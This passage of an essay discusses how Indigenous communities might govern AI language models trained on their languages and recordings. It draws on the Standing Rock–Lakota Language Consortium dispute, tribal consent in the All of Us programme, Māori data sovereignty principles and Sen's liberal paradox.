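The second row assumes that all 100 people take equal turns losing. Unlike the first row, it meets Miller's condition for majority rule, that the same majority should not win every time.

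Proportionality lowers the number of rules the average person agrees with from 8 to 6.8. Giving the minority two rules disappoints 80 people and satisfies 20, so if strength of preference counts, it produces a net gain when those rules matter more than four times as much to each minority member as to each majority member. That is quite possible if the rules determine whether the model can speak the small valley's dialect at all.

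A majority could abuse this method by manipulating the agenda. It could combine the two rules the minority wants with six others in one package, or add trivial rules to the list so that the minority's points have less effect on the rules that matter. Some subjects should not be on the list at all. Neither the majority nor a minority should be able to use points to make the model reveal a woman's medical questions to her family or release another clan's sacred songs.

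### Four safeguards

Reserved seats are the most familiar protection. Levy's *Classifying Cultural Rights* treats guaranteed representation as one type of cultural right, with New Zealand's separate Māori roll as an example. Suppose a minority has two seats on a committee of ten, where a proposal needs six votes. If the other eight members each vote by coin toss, the two seats acting together determine the result 49% of the time. If the eight always vote together, the two seats never determine it. Reserved seats therefore help least when the majority votes as a bloc, which is the case the minority most fears. The people who fill the seats should also be accountable to the minority, since a woman whom the council appoints to represent women may mostly represent the council's views.

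A veto on named subjects works against a solid majority. The small valley could block any rule that marks its words as errors, and women could block changes to how the model describes marriage. But a veto only stops changes. If the data already favour the large valley, the model will keep using the wrong word for "grandmother" even if the small valley vetoes every new proposal. The small valley also needs the power to put a correction on the agenda and have it adopted unless the committee gives a reason against it. Its representatives may also use the veto against dissenters within the valley, so the women there may need protection from both valleys.

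Allowing appeals to an outside body answers White's objection that a body should not judge complaints about its own rules. Kymlicka thinks tribal courts deserve respect but, like national courts, are imperfect, and would prefer to add international monitoring. For a model, a practical version would be a small panel from other Indigenous nations, whose members would know the history but have no stake in the dispute. The panel would have to be cheap, because many tribes, as the Supreme Court noted in *Martinez*, could hardly afford to defend lawsuits in federal court. It would also have to be quick. Lovelace waited more than three and a half years for a decision and until 1985 for the law to change, and a committee might release half a dozen versions of a model in that much time. The panel should therefore be able to suspend a disputed rule while it considers the complaint.

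Finally, dissenters could have a right to build a variant of the model. The small valley could train its own add-on, and the Protestants could have one that translates hymns. Dissenters could then credibly threaten to leave even where no other model works in the language, which gives the committee a reason to listen to them. A variant doesn't help women who object to what the main model tells everyone else. A majority may also use the right as an excuse to tell every critic to build something better. The right is of little use unless dissenters have access to the shared base model and the recordings that the whole community made, a fair part of the budget, and an engineer's time. The variant should follow the same limits on sacred and private material, because otherwise one dissenter could use it to publish what everybody else had agreed to keep closed.

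## When the community overrules an individual member

A right to build a variant protects groups of dissenters, but sometimes a single member wants to do something the community has voted against. An elder signs her recordings over to a software company. A young man asks the model for a story that the committee has closed to the uninitiated. An engineer who belongs to the people trains a model at home and licenses it to a tourism company. The dispute in these cases is about the scope of the community's authority, because each member thinks the matter was not the community's to decide. Their membership is undisputed, since all three are on the roll and had a vote.

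### Giving data, using a model and building one

The three acts differ in whom they affect and how easily anyone can undo them.

| Act | Whom it affects besides the member | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving data | People the recording mentions, and others who hold the same knowledge | Rarely, once a company has trained a model on it |
| Using a model | Usually nobody, unless the member repeats something restricted | The committee can close an account, but the user can't unlearn a story |
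| Building or licensing a model | Everyone who meets the model, and members whom an exclusive licence shuts out | A licence can expire, but published weights stay published |

A committee's case for control is weakest when it comes to how individual members use the model. A woman who asks about contraception does nothing to her neighbours, and the committee could enforce a ban only by tracking who asks what. Forbidding the question would be what Kymlicka calls an internal restriction, because it would limit members' freedom without protecting anyone from outsiders. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what a model's safety rules exclude, who defines those rules, and whether they suppress some populations more than others. A committee could publish the same information about every subject it blocks, so that members at least know what to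 object to.

A member who gives data also affects other people, since few recordings are only about the speaker. Members who are free to ignore a collective refusal can also defeat it. Suppose a people has 200 fluent speakers, and a company needs only one of them to make a synthetic voice. If each speaker has a 1% chance of accepting the company's offer, independently of the others, the chance that all 200 refuse is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The refusal will probably fail unless it binds individual members, but that doesn't mean the community is entitled to bind them.

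The community's grounds for objecting depend on whose material the engineer used to build the model. If he used the community's archive, the community can object as the holder of the recordings, whether or not he is a member. If he used only his own voice and stories he made up, the committee has little to object to except that it dislikes the result. It could refuse to let him use the people's name, which would stop customers from mistaking his model for an official one.

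### The Lakota recordings

Giving and licensing are both involved in a dispute between the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, whose reservation straddles North and South Dakota, and the Lakota Language Consortium, a non-profit that publishes dictionaries, apps and schoolbooks. The dispute is about recordings, but anyone allowed to use them freely could also train an AI model on them.

Two non-Native men, Jan Ullrich and Wilhelm Meya, founded the Lakota Language Consortium, though by 2024 most of its board was Native (Schafer, 2024). In 2005 Ullrich began working with Delores Taken Alive, a fluent speaker born in 1933, and other elders also helped with the dictionary. Speakers signed releases. The Consortium's *Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes one from July 2007, in which Lyle Noisy Hawk gave the Consortium "unrestricted permission to copyright and/or use" sound and video recordings of him, in all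 current or future formats and even "distorted in form". The Tribe attached ten such releases to its complaint, all with the same wording. According to the complaint, Delores Taken Alive also signed an agreement that paid elders up to $50 an hour, and she signed it on the reservation.

In August 2020, after her death, her grandson Ray Taken Alive asked for recordings of her. The local tribal radio station gave him what it had. He says Ullrich told him the Consortium couldn't share its recordings without a grant. Taken Alive, who teaches Lakota at a high school on the reservation, then began posting daily lessons on Facebook based on what his grandmother had taught him. He says he made them with local elders and used none of the Consortium's material, but he soon received a copyright notice. Copyright can cover teaching materials about a language, but not the language itself.

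The Tribe had a similar problem. According to *Losing control of language revitalization* (2022), its members spent years recording elders and translating books, then found that the results were under copyright and they would have to buy them. In May 2022, at Taken Alive's urging, the tribal council banished the Consortium, Meya and Ullrich from its lands. Brewer (2022), in *Lakota elders helped a white man preserve their language*, calls this a rare and severe step. The council also resolved that outside language projects must pay fairly for what speakers supply.

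Five months later, the Consortium sent the Tribe 12 recordings with a free, worldwide and irrevocable licence to use them. This gave the community better access but not ownership, although the Consortium promised on its website that tribes would permanently store and own all the data. In October 2024 the council voted to sue for any recordings of its citizens and for derivative works, which might well include a model trained on the recordings.

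#### Other tribes' positions

The region's tribal governments held different views of the Consortium. In March 2023 the Consortium, Meya, Ullrich and the executive director filed an ethics complaint with South Dakota's education authorities against Taken Alive and his wife, a school principal, accusing them of a defamation campaign. Nine tribes, including Standing Rock, wrote in support of the couple, who kept their teaching licences. The Oglala Sioux Tribe was the only one of South Dakota's nine tribes that sent no letter. It had previously supported the Consortium, which worked with three schools on its Pine Ridge reservation.

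The letters were about two teachers' jobs, so they don't show how nine governments would vote on a licence. Several of the letters came from Dakota tribes, whose language is related to Lakota but has its own forms. But the split does limit whom Standing Rock can claim to speak for. It has a good claim to represent its own elders, but not to decide whether Pine Ridge schools may use Lakota books or a Lakota model.

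### The lawsuit and the motion to dismiss

The Tribe sued in its own court, apparently in 2025. Six of its seven claims are for breach of contract, and the seventh rests on its Cultural Resource Code, which took effect on 6 January 2015. Under the Code, cultural resources "found on tribal lands, are the property of the tribe", and no one may sell, buy or receive them within the reservation. Most of the Code's definition of a cultural resource covers physical things, such as pottery, graves and sacred sites, but the term may also include "intangible resources that represent the Lakota/Dakota language", as well as oral history and oral knowledge.

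The Tribe argues that it automatically owns every cultural story, recording, song, book or interview that a member creates on the reservation, according to mctlaw's post *Lakota Language Consortium Asks Court to Throw Out Standing Rock Lawsuit*. The firm represents the Consortium, so its summary may overstate the Tribe's claim. The Tribe's chairwoman declined to discuss the matter with Schafer in 2024.

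In May 2026 the Consortium asked the court to dismiss the whole case on three grounds:

1. The contract claims are too old. The tribal code gives the court no jurisdiction over a civil action brought more than six years after the dispute arose.
2. The Cultural Resource Code is not retroactive, so it can't cover anything that happened before 2015.
3. The Code should apply to stories, recordings and other intellectual property only if the Tribe already owns them by some other route, for instance because it made them, bought them or received them as a gift.

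On the first point, the Tribe relies on an old English rule that time does not run against the king. The Consortium answers that the tribal deadline covers "any civil action", and that many courts don't apply the old rule when a government sues over a contract as a business would. The Tribe would do better if the court saw it as a government protecting its people's heritage. But a contract claim doesn't fit that role well, and the Consortium says its agreements for the recordings were with individual speakers, not the Tribe.

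If the court accepts the second point, a recording session in 2007 could not itself have broken the Code, although later sales on the reservation still might.

The third concerns individual members most directly. The Consortium warns that, under the Tribe's reading, a member would need the council's permission to sell a painting of a named Lakota landscape, publish a traditional story or earn money by dubbing a film into Lakota. It says members do such things regularly and the Tribe has never objected. This is a serious difficulty, because few people would expect a law that mostly lists graves and burial mounds to cover film dubbing.

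But the Consortium's own reading is too narrow. If the Code covers only recordings and stories that the Tribe already owns, then the sentence that makes cultural resources tribal property is redundant. The council presumably mentioned oral history for a reason. A court could instead apply the Code to knowledge that a speaker passes on, but not to works that a member newly creates. It would then have to decide how to classify an interview, since an elder who retells an old story in her own way is both passing on knowledge and creating something new.

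All of this comes from one party's brief, which naturally presents the other side's case in the form easiest to attack. It is unclear whether the court has ruled.

Ray Taken Alive is himself an individual member of the Tribe, although the Consortium describes the dispute as one between the Tribe and the freedom of individual members. If his grandmother gave exclusive rights to an organization outside the family, her choice could limit what he may do with her recordings. A tribe that never interferes with its members' contracts therefore lets the first member to sign restrict the others.

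### Tribal consent in All of Us

The US National Institutes of Health faced a similar choice on a larger scale and mostly sided with the individual. Its All of Us programme is collecting health records, surveys and DNA from at least a million people. It promised not to recruit on tribal land without the tribe's permission, but people who live there can still join online or at a centre elsewhere without the tribe's approval, according to the All of Us Research Program's *Working with All of Us data*. The programme considered prior approval from every tribe unfeasible because there are 574 federally recognized tribes, not all have a research review board, and it lacked the resources to track which tribe each participant belonged to.

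Tribal organizations objected. The National Indian Health Board wanted the All of Us Research Program to get each tribe's consent before collecting data or specimens from its members, and to let tribes store them locally. USET SPF, an inter-tribal body, argued in *Comments to NIH re All of Us Research Program* (2023) that research on a tribe's citizens can affect the tribe wherever those citizens live and whether or not they agreed to take part.

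The All of Us Research Program's *2023 Tribal Consultation Report* describes how the programme excluded data from participants who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native when it opened its research platform in May 2020. Between March and September 2021, it told those participants about the tribes' concerns and let them withdraw before their data was released. In 2022 two tribal advisory committees persuaded it to wait longer. No elected tribal leader attended the consultation session in September 2023, and only one tribe sent written comments. The programme announced that it would release the data.

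By summer 2026, the platform held data from 31,798 such participants out of 747,028, according to the *2025Q4R6 v9 Data Characterization Report* by Tang, Samarakoon and colleagues. About 22,000 of the 31,798 had supplied genetic data. The programme's rules, set out in *Respectful Research Involving American Indian and Alaska Native (AI/AN) Populations* (2025), forbid researchers to work out which tribe a participant belongs to and allow extra audits of studies that focus on these populations.

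Poor attendance is weak evidence that 574 tribal governments agreed. But a tribal veto would have been hard to apply, because the programme relies on self-identification and doesn't check enrolment. Someone who selects the category may belong to no tribe, and the category also includes people of Central and South American Indian origin. Before tribal consent could be required, someone would have to decide which tribe, if any, may speak for each person.

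The safeguards also conflict with each other. Hiding tribal affiliation makes it harder for a researcher to publish something damaging about a named tribe, but it also prevents a tribe from finding and governing its own members' data unless it signs a partnership with the programme. As of the programme's guidance for researchers, no tribe had signed one. The promise about tribal land sometimes overrides individuals' wishes. The programme limits mailings in postal areas that overlap with tribal land, which can prevent it from sending a brochure even to residents who ask for one, whether or not they are Native.

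The group has a stronger argument for overruling a member about genetic data than about most other kinds, because one member's genome can reveal something about a whole small community, as *A contextual integrity approach to genomic information* notes. A woman's accent reveals less about her cousins than her genome does, though her stories about them may reveal more.

In *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* (Beans, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with experience in the field discussed research on members who live away from tribal lands. They thought individual rights did not override harm to the group, and they based a tribe's duty to protect its citizens on solidarity as well as sovereignty. One remarked that Americans accept the collective rights of corporations but feel "real discomfort with Tribal rights". This is a fair point, since few people call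 it oppression when a company stops an employee from selling its files. But most members are born into a people, rather than agreeing to its terms as an employee does when she takes a job. The organizers also invited experts rather than the people who had volunteered their DNA, and those volunteers might have described solidarity differently.

### The Māori principle

Te Mana Raraunga, a network that promotes Māori data sovereignty, gives the group more weight. Its *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018) calls for balancing individuals' rights, risks and benefits, including privacy, with those of the groups they belong to, and adds, "In some contexts, collective Māori rights will prevail over those of individuals." The Tertiary Education Commission, a New Zealand government agency, repeats the wording in *The principles of Māori data sovereignty*.

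Under the Māori principle, the group prevails in "some contexts", so individuals can prevail in others. The "groups" it refers to could be a family, a tribe or Māori as a whole. The principle doesn't specify the contexts or who identifies them. In *Dickson*, the Canadian judges required a real and irreconcilable conflict before a collective right could defeat an individual one. A committee that adopted the Māori principle would need a similar test. Without one, it could treat any disagreement as one of those contexts.

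Another of the network's principles is easier to apply. The network asks for free, prior and informed consent to all collection and use of Māori data, and for stronger governance where consent is less clearly defined. So if an elder agrees to one named use that she understands, her consent should largely decide whether that use goes ahead. If she signs away all uses in all future formats, as the Lakota speakers did, others have more reason to supervise what happens next. People who signed in 2007 could hardly have imagined a program that would speak new sentences in their voices.

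### Sen's paradox and a restricted story

Both All of Us and Te Mana Raraunga try to respect the individual and the group at once. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that this can be impossible even when the individual and the group each demand very little. He began from the complaint that majority rule is illiberal because it lets other people decide private matters, such as the colour of someone's walls, but his result applies to any method of combining preferences.

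Suppose the model can unlock a restricted story for Ana, for Ben or for nobody. Ana thinks the story should stay closed. If someone must hear it, she would rather it be her, because Ben might repeat it. Ben thinks somebody should hear it and that Ana, who is training as a storyteller, would learn more from it than he would.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Nobody | Ana | Ben |
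| Ben | Ana | Ben | Nobody |

The committee wants to let each of them decide about their own access, and to respect anything they agree on.

1. "Nobody" and "Ana" differ only in whether Ana hears the story, so Ana decides between them. She prefers "nobody", so "nobody" beats "Ana".
2. "Ben" and "nobody" differ only in whether Ben hears it, so Ben decides. "Ben" beats "nobody".
3. Both of them prefer "Ana" to "Ben", so "Ana" beats "Ben".

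Together, the committee's two principles rank "nobody" above "Ana", "Ana" above "Ben", and "Ben" above "nobody". Whichever option the committee picks, one of the principles ranks another option higher.

Adding the option of letting both Ana and Ben hear the story may not break the cycle. If Ana ranks that option last, she can refuse to hear the story, so "Ben alone" beats "both" and the cycle remains.

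The general theorem, as Geist (2009) sets it out in a presentation named after Sen's paper, concerns methods that turn everyone's rankings into group preferences with at least one best option in any finite set. No such method can meet three conditions together:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- At least two people can each settle the group's choice between at least one pair of options.

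The proof has three cases, depending on how the two people's pairs overlap. If both people control the same pair, a contradiction arises whenever they disagree about it. If the pairs share one option, rankings like Ana's and Ben's produce a cycle. If they share none, call the first person's pair x and y and the second person's z and w. Suppose the first ranks the options w, x, y, z and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. The first person's right puts x above y, and the second's puts z above w. Both prefer y to z and w to x, so there is a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z, z beats w, and w beats x. One such combination of rankings in each case is enough, because the method has to work for every combination.

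#### Ways out of the paradox

The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people may choose not to use their rights. If Ana insists on refusing and Ben insists on hearing the story, only Ben hears it, which is her worst outcome. She does better by agreeing to hear it instead of him, which both of them prefer. If the model can unlock the story for both, she would also need Ben to promise not to open it, and a way to hold him to that.

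The committee could instead ignore preferences about other people's access, much as Lagerspetz would exclude "nosy" preferences from the all-affected principle. Ana's wish to keep the story from Ben would then not count, and the agreement in step 3 would no longer be unanimous. But Geist points out that such a preference may reflect concern about what someone will do afterwards. Ana fears that Ben will repeat the story, which is the kind of harm that restrictions on stories exist to prevent.

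A third response is to assume that people won't have the preferences that cause the contradiction. Geist finds this hard to justify when two people and three options are enough to produce it. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* finds that the philosopher Philip Pettit's different account of freedom leads to a similar paradox, which also can't easily be avoided by assuming away the preferences that cause it. Dropping the demand for a best option and choosing between options only two at a time doesn't help much either. Geist shows that the contradiction returns once the conditions apply to choices from the whole set.

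Other theorists think Sen misdescribed rights. In 1992, Wulf Gaertner and colleagues imagined two people who each choose a white or a black shirt. The first most wants both to wear white and least wants to wear white while the other wears black. The second wants the colours to differ and least wants both to wear black. If each avoids the colour that could lead to their worst outcome, the first wears black and the second wears white. The first would rather have worn white too, which would have changed only his own shirt. By Sen's definition the result therefore violates his right, even though nobody told him what to wear.

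On this view, a right gives a person control over their own action but doesn't guarantee an outcome. Ana leaves her login closed, Ben opens his, and the result is "Ben". There is no longer a cycle, but both like this result less than "Ana", which is disappointing but not contradictory. This view of rights seems the best account of what software settings can give people.

A community may instead answer that hearing a restricted story was never a private matter. If the story's keepers decide who hears it, Ben loses the right in step 2, and "nobody" can be chosen without contradiction. This answer is logically sound, but the member who wants access disputes the keepers' authority to decide. Sen's theorem doesn't determine whether access is Ben's business or the keepers', because it applies only after someone has decided which matters are private.

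### Mishra's use of the theorem for AI

Mishra applies the result to models trained on human ratings, arguing that if a democratic process combines everyone's ratings, at most one rater can be sure it will respect her private ethical preferences. For example, a student might not want to see language she considers racist, and Mishra thinks nobody else should have a say in that. Mishra concludes that no model trained this way can align with everyone, and recommends that developers build models for particular groups of users and publicly disclose the voting rules they use.

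Mishra's illustration doesn't produce a cycle as printed. Two raters consider three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it isn't (2), and that its agenda is complicated (3). In order of preference, rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Letting A decide between 1 and 3, and B between 2 and 3, puts 2 above 3 and 3 above 1. Both raters also prefer 3 to 1, so there is no conflict and statement 2 wins. To get a cycle, B would have to rank them 1, 2, 3, which is a strange ranking for someone who, as Mishra describes it, strongly opposes calling the party fascist.

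The theorem doesn't depend on the illustration, but Mishra concludes too much from the theorem. Sen proved that no method can guarantee both principles for every set of preferences, but the preferences of a real group of users may not clash. A model also doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. If the student turns on a filter and her classmate doesn't, both can have what they want, as long as neither minds what the other reads.

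Making the group smaller doesn't remove the problem either. Ana and Ben belong to the same people and speak the same language, and two people are enough for a cycle. A model for one community avoids many disagreements with outsiders, but it may make the members' disagreements about each other more noticeable. Few members care what others ask about most subjects, such as verb practice, but they do care what others ask about restricted stories. Conflict is therefore most likely on the subjects where the community most wants a rule.

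### Weighing the reasons

An elder did not invent her language and probably heard most of her stories from others, so the rest of her people have a real interest in what she does with them. This shared heritage usually supports their claim to share in the material, but not a power to stop her from sharing it. A novelist also works in an inherited language, and nobody thinks her neighbours may block her novel.

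For most recordings, that points to two limited rules. A member could license her words, but not exclusively, and whoever records her would have to give a copy to her family or the community. The second rule resembles OCAP's principle of possession. Together, the rules would have let Delores Taken Alive take her fee and let her grandson hear her voice without asking the Consortium. A company might pay less for a non-exclusive licence, so the community should consider making up the difference if it imposes the rule for everyone's benefit.

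These rules don't protect a clan song or a story that only initiates may hear. The person who learned it usually accepted conditions, and granting a license doesn't release her from a promise she made to others. The community, or the clan, may therefore overrule her even if she is sincere and well paid.

Harm to others can also justify stopping a member, but it matters who would be harmed. If a recording reveals a family's illness, the family should decide whether to allow it. If neither the speaker nor her relatives objected, a council that blocked the recording would be overruling all of them on the grounds of protecting them.

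The elder's best reply is that she consented, but how strong a reply that is depends on what she agreed to. *From biocolonialism to emancipation*, on genetic research with Indigenous Australians, cites the anthropologist Emma Kowal's view that "blank" consent, given without specific research aims, is uninformed by definition. That may be too strict, since an adult can knowingly take a risk on uses she can't foresee. Still, a release for a dictionary is poor evidence that a speaker wanted her voice used for a chatbot. A living speaker can say whether she wants that. If she hears the synthetic voice, understands who will use it and agrees, the committee needs a better reason to refuse than discomfort.

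Authorship works in a similar way. The film dubber and the painter in the Consortium's examples have a strong claim to sell what they made. The engineer wrote code and trained a model, which gives him a claim to the code but not to forty hours of other people's speech. As a member, he has a vote on the archive but does not own it.

Freedom of speech is a stronger objection to broad rules than to narrow ones. The Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968 forbids US tribal governments to abridge it, though after *Martinez* a member would usually have to raise the complaint in a tribal forum. A member forbidden to license a sacred story for a model could still tell it to her grandchildren, argue about it and criticize the council. A rule that required permission for any paid use of the language would be much more dangerous, because the council could refuse permission to a journalist who criticized it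 in Lakota. Private owners can also threaten speech. Taken Alive says the Consortium threatened him with a million-dollar lawsuit, and it asked a state board to act against his teaching licence.

Publishing a model can't be undone, which is a good reason to make a member wait while others object. But an elder of eighty-seven may die before the committee decides, and then nobody can record her. If she consents, the committee can let her record now and seal the recordings until she and the others concerned agree on a use. It should pay her for the sessions straight away, so that the delay doesn't hold up her pay.
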